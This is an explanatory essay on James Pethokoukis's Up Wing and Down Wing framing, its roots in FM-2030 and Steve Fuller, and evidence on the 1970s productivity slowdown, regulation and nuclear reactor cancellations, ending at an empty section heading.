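# James Pethokoukis's up-wing and down-wing framing, the lost optimism of the 1970s, and the case for faster AI

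## What do "up wing" and "down wing" mean, and where do the terms come from?

"Up Wing" and "Down Wing" are names for two attitudes toward the future. Up Wing people expect fast technological progress and economic growth to solve big problems. Down Wing people accept or even want limits, and expect change to do harm. The names go back to the 1970s, and James Pethokoukis has recently built an account of American history around them. Pethokoukis is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. He writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!* and published *The Conservative Futurist* in 2023. He believes that America turned Down Wing around 1970, that this helped cause the long slowdown he calls the Great Downshift, and that slowing artificial intelligence would repeat the mistake.

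The argument relies on two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it rises when workers get more machines or find better ways of using what they have. Economists separate these two causes by calculating total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the stock of capital by 3%, and that capital earns a third of all income. Labour productivity has grown by about 2%. The extra inputs account for about 1.7 points of the growth in output (a third of 3, plus two thirds of 1), which leaves 1.3 points for total factor productivity. Economists often interpret that remainder as technological progress, though it also includes anything else they failed to measure.

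The precautionary principle, which also matters here, is the rule that governments should restrict a new activity until someone shows that it is safe. Some versions are much stricter than others. The sociologist Steve Fuller (2018), in *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation*, describes it as a ban on innovations with great capacity for harm, whatever their benefits. Rupert Read defends a weaker version that is much harder to attack: where the stakes are high, a lack of certainty should not stop people from taking protective action.

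### FM-2030 and the human predicament

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, an Iranian diplomat's son born in Belgium in 1930, coined the terms. According to Benjamin Tiven, in *The Future Takes Forever*, Esfandiary played basketball for Iran at the 1948 Olympics, worked for a United Nations commission on Palestine and wrote three novels before he turned to futurism. In the 1980s he changed his name to FM-2030, after the year he would turn 100. He died of cancer in 2000, and a cryonics company in Arizona keeps his body in liquid nitrogen.

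His *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* appeared in 1973. Its central charge, in the passage Alexander Thomas quotes in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, is that left and right are both "resigned to humanity's basic predicament" and only try to make life better within it. Up-Wingers "accept no human predicament as permanent". The predicament is above all death, then confinement to one planet and one fragile body. By this standard conservatives, liberals and left-wing radicals are all "down", because they disagree about how to arrange life but all accept these limits.

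The Up-Wingers' short manifesto, which Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* (2006) reprints, calls for an end to ageing and death, the colonisation of the solar system, limitless energy and food, direct electronic voting in place of elected representatives, and a global citizenship beyond nations. Esfandiary went further into private life in his 1973 book. In Reason's *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, a review from the 1970s, the libertarian William Danks complained that Esfandiary wanted to abolish marriage, make the conception and rearing of children a collective matter, ban sporting contests, and have a United Nations council plan transport and communications. Danks had loved the previous book but thought this one was state socialism with computers. In an article that Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)* excerpts, Esfandiary also expected that by about 2010 disease would have vanished and death would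 be rare, accidental and reversible.

### Fuller's question about risk

Fuller, who teaches at the University of Warwick, revived the axis in the 2010s with a different dividing line. He saw the left and the right as coalitions. The left joins technocrats, who want experts to run things from above, to communitarians, who want communities to run them from below. The right joins libertarians to traditionalists. Fuller (2012) predicted that these coalitions would break up and recombine, turning the political spectrum by 90 degrees. Libertarians and technocrats would form an "up" pole, and traditionalists and communitarians would form a "down" pole.

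A shared attitude to risk would unite each of the new groups. In IEET's *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller says "precautionary" policymakers concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes, while "proactionary" ones concentrate on promoting the best available opportunities. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he said that proactionaries think about compensation for damages where precautionaries see irreversible loss. Proactionaries also regard standing still as a risk, since a species that refuses to change in a changing world may die out.

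Thomas, who is hostile to all up-wing thought, accurately describes how Fuller changed the term. "Up" had meant a commitment to an imagined future beyond the human predicament, and Fuller made it a position in present-day politics on how to get there. Fuller is himself a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to carry people past their biological limits), but a voter can take a side on risk without having any view on immortality, so people with more ordinary ambitions could use the axis too.

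### What Pethokoukis keeps and what he drops

In *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing* (2022), published in Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis credits FM-2030 with the term "up wing" but names Herman Kahn as the model for his own thinking. Kahn was a Cold War theorist of nuclear war who became a cheerful forecaster of capitalist abundance in the 1970s. "I'm not a transhumanist," Pethokoukis told Brink Lindsey in *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis* (2024). He keeps FM-2030's upward outlook, abundance, space colonies and promise to get past left and right, but drops the world planning council and the abolition of death, marriage and the nation.

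Pethokoukis's book calls what remains a "solution-oriented future optimism". FM-2030 would probably have called most of it Down, because more housing, reactors and research funding make life better within the human predicament, which is what he accused the left and right of settling for. But Pethokoukis has not broken completely with FM-2030. According to The Dispatch's review, *Standing Beside History, Yelling ‘Go!’*, the book admiringly quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil on a "post-biological future" and praises the dream of one global society without divisions of nationality.

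Pethokoukis writes in the book that Down Wing "is about accepting limits, even yearning for them". The 2022 essay describes Down Wingers as believing that stagnation is a fact of life, that one person's gain is another's loss, that faster growth would only enrich billionaires and harm the environment, and that rich countries must learn to live more poorly. Pethokoukis told Human Progress that they treat any new technology as "guilty until proven innocent", which is how he describes the precautionary principle. He would put the burden of proof on defenders of the status quo.

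Pethokoukis applies the labels to almost anything, including people, policies, decades and television. He calls *Star Trek* Up Wing and most current Hollywood films Down Wing. He considers the second half of the 1990s the most Up Wing period that most living Americans can remember. His list of Up Wing achievements includes the Panama Canal, Social Security, the Marshall Plan, the interstate highways, the Moon landing, the internet and the Covid vaccines.

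He also thinks this divide matters more than left against right, and always has. In the essay, he groups Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, two centre-left journalists who want America to build more, with the investor Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk, and asks where the four belong on the usual spectrum. He made a better argument in the conversation with Lindsey, saying that if a country gets housing and energy roughly right, that will change people's lives more than whether the top tax rate is 42%, 49% or 52%. He is quite possibly right about those issues, but the divide may not always have mattered more, since it is hard to see how the American fights over slavery or civil rights would sort into Up and Down.

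### In what sense is it conservative?

Pethokoukis admits that "conservative futurist" sounds like an oxymoron. He told Human Progress that a conservative preserves the best of an inheritance, improves it and hands it on, and that the inheritance worth preserving is liberal democracy and market capitalism. He likes to cite the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. He wants America to recover the expectations it had in the 1960s without going back to being the country it was then.

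Lindsey, a friendly interviewer, listed Pethokoukis's positions and asked what kind of conservative held them: double the government's research budget, admit more immigrants, build denser cities, perhaps introduce a basic income, and put observatories on the Moon. Pethokoukis conceded that people like him are not "legion on the right" and that he could have called the book *Up Wing*. He kept the other title partly because it was accurate, since he works at a conservative think tank, and partly because he enjoyed the tension.

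Robert Bellafiore found the tension less productive. In *Accelerating to Where?*, an early 2024 review in The New Atlantis, he pointed out that the book's definition of conservatism fits Barack Obama's voters as well as Mitt Romney's. Part of this is a quarrel over a word, because Pethokoukis says plainly that he means classical liberalism. But they also disagree on substance. Bellafiore thinks that conservatives learn what ought to change by studying the past, and that some of the limits they defend are worth defending. As he reads it, the book treats a religious conservative's horror at human genetic engineering as aversion to risk, although judging an act to be wrong doesn't involve estimating its risks.

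### Does one axis sort people well?

Bellafiore's larger complaint is that the scheme leaves out politics. He argues that political disputes are about ends, and that some good ends exclude others. In his view, Pethokoukis replaces these disputes with technical calculations about means, as though everyone already agreed on the ends. Bellafiore's example is the federal subsidy for semiconductor factories, which the Commerce Department tied to child care. More child care and more factories are both good, but here one gets in the way of the other, and favouring progress is no help in choosing between them.

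Pethokoukis offers a partial reply in his interviews. He doesn't want a "department of the future" in Washington. He thinks people should build the future from the bottom up through their own decisions, so that nobody has to agree on a destination. This works reasonably well for products that people can choose not to use, but poorly for the cases that worry Bellafiore most, such as mass surveillance and artificial wombs. Permitting them changes the society everybody lives in, including those who would have refused them, and forbidding them is also a collective decision.

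The Dispatch's reviewer shares most of Pethokoukis's policy agenda but faults the book's attempt at persuasion. The reviewer credits him with acknowledging that industrialisation shattered lives in nineteenth-century England, and that ordinary American wages have risen only about 5% since the Nixon years after inflation. Yet the book has little to offer the people who lose out. It mostly proposes better stories, through optimistic films, new World's Fairs and a "Genesis Clock" that would answer the Doomsday Clock by counting toward a dawn of progress. Shortly before publication, Human Progress asked Pethokoukis what he would tell someone afraid of losing a job or a home town's economy. He said that people need to believe that they can adapt, that there will be programmes to train them and that their children will live in a better world, but that he could not promise that nobody would end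 up worse off. The answer is candid, but it gives a sceptic no reason to hold those beliefs.

In her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, the libertarian journalist Virginia Postrel made a distinction so similar to Pethokoukis's that Lindsey asked him whether he had read the book. He had, and he recommended it warmly. But the two distinctions differ. Postrel told The UnPopulist that "dynamists" prize learning, while their opponents prize stability or control. Those opponents include reactionaries, who want a stable society, and technocrats, who want progress as long as it follows their plan. Fuller's Up pole is an alliance of libertarians and technocrats, whom Postrel would place on opposite sides.

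Pethokoukis counts building the internet as an Up Wing triumph. But an early review of Postrel's book, the Washington Examiner's *FORWARD TO THE FUTURE*, presents Al Gore and his "information superhighway" as the typical technocrat, an enemy of progress who uses its language. Most of the other items on Pethokoukis's list are government programmes too, several of them with a fixed goal that officials set in advance. When The Hub asked him about such "missions", he said that they can work, that governments should be cautious with them, and that they suit problems where time is short. His position is sensible, but it falls on both sides of Postrel's line. "Up Wing" thus names a coalition whose members want fast progress but disagree about who should direct it.

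Pethokoukis has suggested two quick tests of whether someone is Up Wing or Down Wing, and they can give different results. He told Human Progress that polling people on technology in general is hard and that their view of nuclear power is "a great stand-in". He also said that anyone whose first thought about AI is that it will kill us or take our jobs is a Down Wing enemy of progress. A person who wants more nuclear reactors and more flats but is frightened of advanced AI passes the first test and fails the second, and Pethokoukis's definitions don't rank one above the other. Dan Zimmer, in *A New Political Compass*, uses a different Up/Down scheme, based on whether people see life chiefly as information to expand or as a system to keep in balance. He puts the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, on the Up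 side, whereas Pethokoukis's AI test would put it on the Down side.

A single axis is a fair summary if someone's opinion of one technology, such as nuclear reactors, predicts their opinion of another, such as gene editing. Perhaps it does, but Pethokoukis assumes this without showing it. Fuller's criterion gives some reason to expect exceptions. If the proactionary attitude rests on the belief that people can repair most damage or pay for it, then someone can hold that attitude toward nearly every technology but abandon it for one whose damage they believe nobody could undo. That person and Pethokoukis disagree about the facts of that technology, and calling one of them Down Wing does not help settle who is right.

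## How does Pethokoukis explain the slowdown of the 1970s?

Pethokoukis defends the Up Wing attitude mainly with a story about American history. He argues that a society's picture of the future shapes what its government funds and forbids, that those decisions affect how fast technology improves, and that technology largely determines how fast people get richer. This worked in America's favour in the 1950s and 1960s. Around 1970, in his account, Americans began to expect worse from the future, while Washington added rules and spent a smaller share of national income on research. Pethokoukis dates the Great Downshift to 1973, and he hurried his book out in 2023 to mark the fiftieth anniversary.

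### What people expected in the 1960s

The best-known relics of the old optimism are Disneyland's Tomorrowland and *The Jetsons*, a 1962 cartoon about a family with a flying car. Ezra Klein noted when he interviewed Pethokoukis for The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast* (2024) that, by the cartoon's timeline, George Jetson was born in 2022. Pethokoukis argues that serious people were predicting much the same future. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the Hudson Institute did so for a living, as did analysts at the RAND Corporation, a defence think tank. Lindsey enjoyed those projections more than anything else in the book and was astonished that such "buttoned-down" people had written them.

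Pethokoukis also describes a conference of chief executives, government officials and think-tank researchers who mostly agreed that the growth of the 1960s would continue unless there was a nuclear war. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) warned that change would come too fast for people to bear. According to Pethokoukis, President Nixon considered building a thousand nuclear reactors across the country as a follow-up to the Moon landings.

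These forecasts are good evidence of the mood, which is what Pethokoukis mostly needs, but weaker evidence of what America could have achieved. The forecasters had all just lived through two decades of unusually fast growth and were projecting that trend forward, so their agreement adds little to that evidence.

### How large was the slowdown?

Growth in labour productivity did fall abruptly. The table combines older figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* with newer ones for the last two business cycles. All the figures cover nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of American output.

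| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 1973–1979 | 1.2 | 58 |
| 1979–1990 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 1990–1995 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 2000–2005 | 3.0 | 23 |
| 2005–2008 | 1.7 | 41 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 | 47 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 | 32 |

Total factor productivity growth also fell, from 2.0% a year between 1960 and 1973 to zero between 1973 and 1981, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*. Additional capital per hour worked contributed about as much in the second period as in the first, so the slowdown looks more like a problem with technology than with investment, which supports Pethokoukis's explanation. But technology surely made some progress in those eight years, and the zero probably also reflects other troubles, such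 as the oil shocks.

Productivity growth has improved recently. Output per hour grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In 2026 it grew at an annualised rate of 0.8% in the first quarter, 2.1% in the second and 3.6% in the third, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Quarterly growth is volatile, so the average of 2.2% a year since late 2019 is more informative. That is about halfway between the 1.5% of the previous cycle and the post-war 2.8%. Total factor productivity has grown by 1.0% a year in the current cycle, compared with 0.4% between 2005 and 2018 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

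The especially weak stretch that followed the internet boom seems to be over, but it's too early to say the same of the Great Downshift. Growth of 2.2% is roughly the average since 1947, which includes the slump. The revival of 1995 to 2005 was stronger than the present one and still faded. In 2011 Lindsey thought the bad years of the 1970s and 1980s had been an aberration, and he changed his mind only after several more years of disappointing growth. Pethokoukis, by contrast, has become more hopeful. He began the book in 2020 as "far more of a lament", with the working title *Lost Future*, but his outlook improved as he watched SpaceX, gene-editing cures and ChatGPT arrive.

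Because growth compounds, output per hour would roughly quadruple in 50 years at 2.8% a year, but only about double at 1.4%, the average rate from 1973 to 1995. By then, people would produce about half as much per hour at the lower rate as they would at the higher one.

Pethokoukis told Klein that the economy could have been two or three times its present size, and that a median family now making $80,000 might be making $150,000. The income figure is close to the doubling in the example. However, thanks to the internet boom and the recent improvement, productivity growth since 1973 has actually averaged nearly 1.8%, not 1.4%. Steady growth of 2.8% would have made output per hour about 1.7 times what it is today, so "twice" is a modest exaggeration. "Three times" is a big one, because with the same hours of work it would have required productivity to grow by almost 4% a year for half a century,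 much faster than in the post-war boom.

### Causes beyond anyone's control

Pethokoukis blames bad decisions for only part of the slowdown. By the 1970s, he says, Americans were already using combustion engines nearly everywhere they were useful, and every factory had electricity. The large gains from those inventions were over, and nothing comparable replaced them. Lindsey attributes a fuller version of this argument to the economist Robert Gordon. In Gordon's account, the decades around 1900 produced several inventions, including electricity, the engine and modern materials, that each opened up many new industries. The past half-century has produced only one on that scale, information technology.

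Pethokoukis also accepts that research has become harder. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, they find that research productivity falls by about 5% a year, halving roughly every fourteen years.

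Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) dispute this in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a working paper that uses confidential Census Bureau records. They point out that if research were becoming so much less productive, companies should have noticed and cut back, yet companies have kept spending more on research and development (R&D). Using data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimated that the marginal return to R&D, the extra revenue a firm gets from adding a dollar to its accumulated research, had doubled since the 1970s.

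Ando and colleagues explain the puzzle by obsolescence. A firm should keep investing in research until the return just covers the cost, which depends on interest rates, the after-tax price of research and how quickly the results lose value. Interest rates and after-tax costs fell over the period, so if firms still required a much higher return, their results must have been losing value faster. Ando and colleagues find that rivals' research is a large part of the reason. For example, Nokia stopped developing its cheap smartphones when Apple and Google produced better ones.

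The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues measure how much growth the whole economy gets per researcher, whereas Ando and colleagues measure what a firm gets from its own research. A firm that displaces a rival's product can earn the rival's entire revenue, but the economy gains only the difference in quality between the old product and the new one. So firms could find good ideas as easily as ever, even if those ideas add less to growth than they used to.

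Another study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), challenges the assumption that a given growth in ideas always produces the same growth in output. Using patents to measure ideas, it finds that a firm that raised its R&D spending by 1% tended to get 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to see faster growth in sales per worker. But the growth that patents don't account for declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure among the things that could in principle hold growth back while ideas keep coming. Pethokoukis's self-inflicted causes could therefore be responsible, although the study doesn't show that they were.

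Patents cover only some ideas, and neither set of Census data begins before 1976, so these studies can't show whether ideas became harder to find when the slump started. A steady decline in research productivity also doesn't explain a sudden break in 1973. Pethokoukis told Klein that these theories were probably all true but that "our decisions mattered" too, so he doesn't need to settle the dispute.

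### Causes he calls self-inflicted

Two of those decisions seem "screamingly obvious" to Pethokoukis. America stopped spending on research the way it had in the 1960s, and it began to regulate as though rules had no effect on innovation.

Pethokoukis attributes the decline in research spending mainly to the end of the space race. Once the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, interest in paying for further space exploration disappeared. He is fond of *For All Mankind*, a television series in which the Soviets land first, the competition continues and technology keeps advancing. Over the longer term, federal spending on education, infrastructure and scientific research combined fell from an average of about 2.5% of GDP between 1965 and 1980 to below 1.5% in 2017, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank.

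On regulation, Pethokoukis's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. He says signs of trouble appeared within a few years. The Alaska pipeline proved difficult to build, and a dam in Tennessee became a national joke when the Endangered Species Act held it up to protect a tiny fish, the snail darter. He expects any country that gets rich to start caring about what its factories put into the rivers, and he thinks some correction was unavoidable. He objects only to the extent of it, because America overcorrected and then kept it up for fifty years. He also blames his own side, because the conservatives whom voters trusted to deregulate never made the 1970 law a priority.

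Pethokoukis thinks these mistakes did the most damage in nuclear power. He told Klein that nobody could have built Nixon's thousand reactors under the rules emerging in the 1970s. If America had gotten nuclear power "more right", as France did, he believes climate change might hardly be a political issue today.

Pethokoukis also points to changes in the culture. The original *Star Trek* was made in the 1960s, and by the time he was watching the repeats, new science fiction had turned dystopian. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, and the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara had taught people to look for the damage industry does. *The Late Great Planet Earth* told millions of Christian readers that the end times were near. Vietnam and Watergate undermined trust in the government, universities and companies that would have had to build the promised future.

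He thinks this matters because people become more cautious as they get richer and will accept the risks of new technology only if they can picture the benefits. Public intellectuals and Hollywood used to supply that picture. He complains that news stories about AI now come with a killer robot, and that *Extrapolations*, a drama series about the future of the climate, left out nuclear power.

### Ray Fair and the shorter view

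Pethokoukis told Klein that one reason he wrote the book was a paper by the Yale economist Ray Fair. In *U.S. Infrastructure*, Fair reported that America's stock of infrastructure has been shrinking relative to GDP since about 1970. The federal government began running large, persistent deficits at about the same time. Fair did not find the same infrastructure pattern in other countries, and he concluded that the United States had become "less future oriented".

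Marginal Revolution's *U.S. Infrastructure* (2025) quotes a version of the paper that describes this as a rise in the social discount rate, the rate at which a society marks down benefits that arrive later. At 2% a year, a $100 benefit that arrives in fifty years is worth about $37 today. At 4% it is worth about $14, and a bridge that looked worth building no longer does. A government that discounts the future more heavily will also borrow more, since repayment comes later.

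Fair infers the attitude from the spending. The deficits and the missing infrastructure are facts, but Fair only speculates about what caused them, and in an earlier version of the paper he doubted that anyone could explain the change.

The attitude Fair describes also may not be the Down Wing one. Someone who neglects roads and runs up debts is impatient, but not necessarily afraid of new technology. Many of the environmentalists Pethokoukis calls Down Wing cared enough about the future to want to give up some growth for their grandchildren's sake. Fair's evidence supports the claim that something changed in America around 1970, but gives little reason to think the change was a loss of faith in technology.

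### How much does he attribute to culture?

Pethokoukis says the slowdown was probably "multi-causal," but he has not given a figure in his interviews with Lindsey or Klein. He told Lindsey that the deep question is why it lasted so long rather than why it happened. He uses culture mainly to explain why it lasted.

This is a more modest claim than the chain from culture to policy to growth, and it fits his evidence better. He says research spending fell because America had won the space race, which isn't really a Down Wing reason. He also says the politicians who passed the environmental laws believed the economy was strong enough to give people clean air and everything else. If anything, they were too optimistic about growth. He brings in pessimism later, to explain why the country didn't change course once the damage was visible. But he also attributes that failure to politicians taking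 years to notice the problem and then underestimating it, proposing a tax cut or a small research programme when much more was needed.

He also doesn't say how much of the lost growth better decisions could have saved. His estimate that the economy could be two or three times as large assumes that America could have avoided the whole slowdown, but he accepts that some of it was beyond anyone's control. If America had avoided half of it, productivity would have grown by about 2.3% a year since 1973, and output per hour would now be around 30% higher.

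## Does the historical record support his explanation?

Other rich countries made different decisions in the 1970s, so their records offer a rough test of how much America's mattered.

### Why did no other country pull ahead?

If American mistakes caused the slowdown, a rich country that avoided them should have overtaken the United States by now. Klein raised this objection on The Ezra Klein Show in May 2024. He agrees that America has made it much too hard to build and was writing a book about the problem, so he was also questioning his own thesis. He compared the lost growth to a trillion-dollar bill on the sidewalk. People once expected Japan to pick it up, and at other times Germany, but Klein couldn't think of any large rich country that had "really got it right".

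Productivity growth also fell in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s. Both had been growing faster than America, partly by adopting technology that Americans already used, and they were bound to slow as they caught up. But they were still behind in 1973, so a country with better policies could have kept closing the gap and then moved ahead.

Pethokoukis replied that other countries may have made mistakes too. He also said that some causes, such as the rising difficulty of research, held everyone back, and that each country's decisions then made matters better or worse. This is reasonable, but if common causes slowed Europe and Japan, they presumably slowed America too, and American decisions explain only the rest of its slowdown. The reply also makes Ray Fair's work on infrastructure less useful to him, because Fair found the infrastructure decline only in America, while productivity slowed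 in Europe and Japan too.

He could argue that American mistakes slowed everyone, since other countries rely on American inventions. He came close to this when Klein asked why France had not developed small, cheap reactors. He answered that less innovative countries were unlikely to advance the frontier. This argument might explain why no country is ahead today, but it explains the 1970s less well, because Europe and Japan still had American technology left to adopt then.

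Pethokoukis and Klein both think caution comes with getting richer, a cause that could operate in every country. But that would make the cause wealth, rather than something specific to America around 1970. This explanation would also be very hard to test, because nobody knows what a rich country without a preoccupation with safety looks like. Works in Progress' *Anti-growth safetyism* (2022) points out that this preoccupation seems to have arisen in every developed country.

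### Would the economy be four times larger?

Pethokoukis's most dramatic evidence on regulation is a study he cites in the book. According to The American Conservative's *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, the study contends that the American economy could be nearly four times larger if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level.

The economists John Dawson and John Seater published that estimate in 2013. They measured regulation by counting the pages of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal rule in force and grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They fitted a model in which the trend in output depends on the page count and on tax rates, then calculated what output would have been if the page count had never risen. The John Locke Foundation's *How big is big?* quotes their result that GDP would have been $53.9 trillion in 2011 instead of $15.1 trillion.

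That is 3.6 times as much. To open that gap in 62 years, regulation must have cut growth by about two percentage points a year, which is the drag Dawson and Seater report. The slowdown they are helping to explain was much smaller, with productivity growth averaging only about one point less since 1973 than before. The Joint Economic Committee's *Entrepreneurship and the Decline of American Growth*, a congressional report, estimates that the economy would have been about 50% larger in 2022 if it had kept growing at its earlier rate of almost 4% a year. Dawson and Seater's estimate implies an economy about 260% larger in 2011. Their average drag also covers the post-war boom, which implies that growth then would have been nearly 6% a year without new regulation.

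The estimate has varied widely from one version to the next. *Regulation and the Macroeconomy* (Dawson and Seater, 2005) used the same page count and found that regulation had reduced output by about 10%. *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth* (Dawson and Seater, 2008) put the drag at about one point a year, which would make the unregulated economy 1.8 times as large. The version published in 2013 doubled the drag to about two points a year. *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson, 2020) added eleven years of data and found about half the 2013 effect on total factor productivity. Dawson's latest figure for the drag on GDP is 1.4 points.

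Dawson acknowledges that the instability likely arose in part because the 2013 productivity model was flexible enough to fit random fluctuations in the past. It estimated 23 parameters from 57 years of data, whereas his newer model has 15.

The update fits Pethokoukis's timing better. In the 2013 version, regulation's drag on productivity moved in the wrong direction to explain the slowdown. In the new version, the drag worsened from the mid-1960s until about 1980, as productivity growth was falling. But the page count grew fastest in the early 1950s, in the middle of the boom, and by 2016 its growth was close to a historical low, yet productivity was doing badly again. Dawson suggests that old rules pile up and interact, though he says his model may not capture this.

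Works in Progress identifies a deeper problem, which is that the calculation assumes only regulation and taxes change the growth trend. If oil shocks or a shortage of great inventions slowed the economy while the number of pages of regulation was growing, the model will attribute that slowdown to regulation.

Other research gives smaller, more believable estimates. Works in Progress prefers a study that compared productivity before and after deregulation in industries across 15 developed countries. The study implies that regulation lowers US growth by about one percentage point a year, although the effect may not be permanent. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.8 points a year between 1980 and 2012. Without that loss, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012. However, this estimate can't show what happened in 1973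 because it only starts in 1980.

### Did regulation reduce the number of new businesses?

New businesses made up 13.7% of all American business establishments in 1980 and 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. Workers also moved between jobs less often. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, tested whether federal rules were responsible. Because page counts give every page equal weight, they used a database that counts restrictive words such as "must" and "prohibited" and estimates which industries each part of the code affects. If regulation were the cause, the decline should have been largest in heavily regulated industries. It was widespread in heavily and lightly regulated industries alike, and they found no significant relationship between regulation and the decline.

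Goldschlag and Tabarrok's tests begin in 1999 and cover only federal rules, so they miss both the 1970s and local restrictions on housing. They also measure business openings and closings and job turnover rather than productivity. A rule that made every firm a little less efficient might leave all of those rates unchanged. Bailey and Thomas, in a 2017 study that the White House cites, did find fewer start-ups in more regulated industries. Still, Goldschlag and Tabarrok's results make it harder to believe that the sheer quantity of federal rules is what has been slowing the economy.

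Pethokoukis's argument doesn't need that belief, because his best examples are rules that can stop a project. Works in Progress distinguishes these from ordinary compliance costs, such as paperwork and workplace signs. Nuclear plants, for example, have to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". That standard has no fixed endpoint, so each technical improvement can lead to stricter safety demands instead of cheaper power. Nobody has a data set that measures the cost of such rules across the economy. The page counts don't show that he is right about them, though he may well be.

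All these estimates also leave out most of what the rules achieved. Klein, who grew up near Los Angeles, told Pethokoukis that the smog is much better than it was. Cleaner air helps people live longer, healthier lives, but GDP includes very little of that benefit, so a law can slow measured growth and still be worth having. Pethokoukis has a stronger case against the procedures. A limit on emissions directly makes the air cleaner, whereas the studies required by the National Environmental Policy Act can delay a transmission line for clean energy as easily as a coal plant.

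### When did utilities stop ordering reactors?

Nuclear power ought to be Pethokoukis's strongest case, since America had the technology and largely stopped building reactors. The American Conservative, summarising the book, blames an obsession with safety and says utilities finished barely half of 129 approved projects after the partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. But orders for new reactors had dried up years earlier. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

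| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for all 100 cancellations from the utilities or from state regulators' decisions. Most had more than one reason. Lower forecasts of electricity demand contributed to about half, and trouble raising money to 44. Changing or uncertain regulation contributed to 37 but was never the only reason. In 18 cases another source of power had become more economical, and in six a state refused permission.

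Until 1972, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, which meant doubling their capacity every decade. The 1973 oil embargo made electricity more expensive and slowed the economy. By the early 1980s, the forecasts had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2%, depending on the region, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

Utilities also had trouble paying for new plants. In the early 1960s, private utilities raised only 30% of their new capital from outside investors, but by the end of the 1970s they needed to raise more than half that way, when interest rates were high and utility share prices were low. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, as their finances worsened and they expected less demand.

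The government still issued 46 reactor construction permits between 1975 and 1978, but utilities ordered only 13 new reactors, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2007*. In this case the slower economy helped cause the retreat from nuclear power, which is the reverse of what Pethokoukis's explanation requires.

Regulation still deserves a good share of the blame. The Energy Information Administration says changing safety rules lengthened planning and raised construction costs, which made plants harder to finance and less competitive with coal. Regulation was therefore partly responsible for some of the cancellations that utilities attributed to money. Weaker demand affected every kind of plant, but utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units in the same period, with about a fifth of the cancelled reactors' total capacity. GAO, Congress's auditor, also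 blamed a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system in *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), but it listed other causes too, including shortages of materials and skilled workers and low productivity on building sites.

Falling demand and tight money probably explain most of the sudden stop in reactor orders in 1974 and 1975. Regulation better explains why plants already under way became so expensive, and perhaps why utilities did not start ordering again. Nixon's thousand reactors would have been hard to build under any rules. Utilities had ordered only 251 by the time they stopped, and they had placed those orders assuming that demand would keep doubling.

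France shows that a rich democracy could have built far more nuclear plants than America did. It gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and if America had done the same it would have burned much less coal. But Klein pointed out that France doesn't have wildly abundant energy, despite heavy state support for its reactors. Works in Progress adds that French construction costs kept rising after the 1970s, as they did in America, but that the French state was more willing to absorb them. French productivity growth slowed anyway, so France's experience gives little reason to think a similar American programme would have prevented the Great Downshift.

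### Research money and the post-war lead

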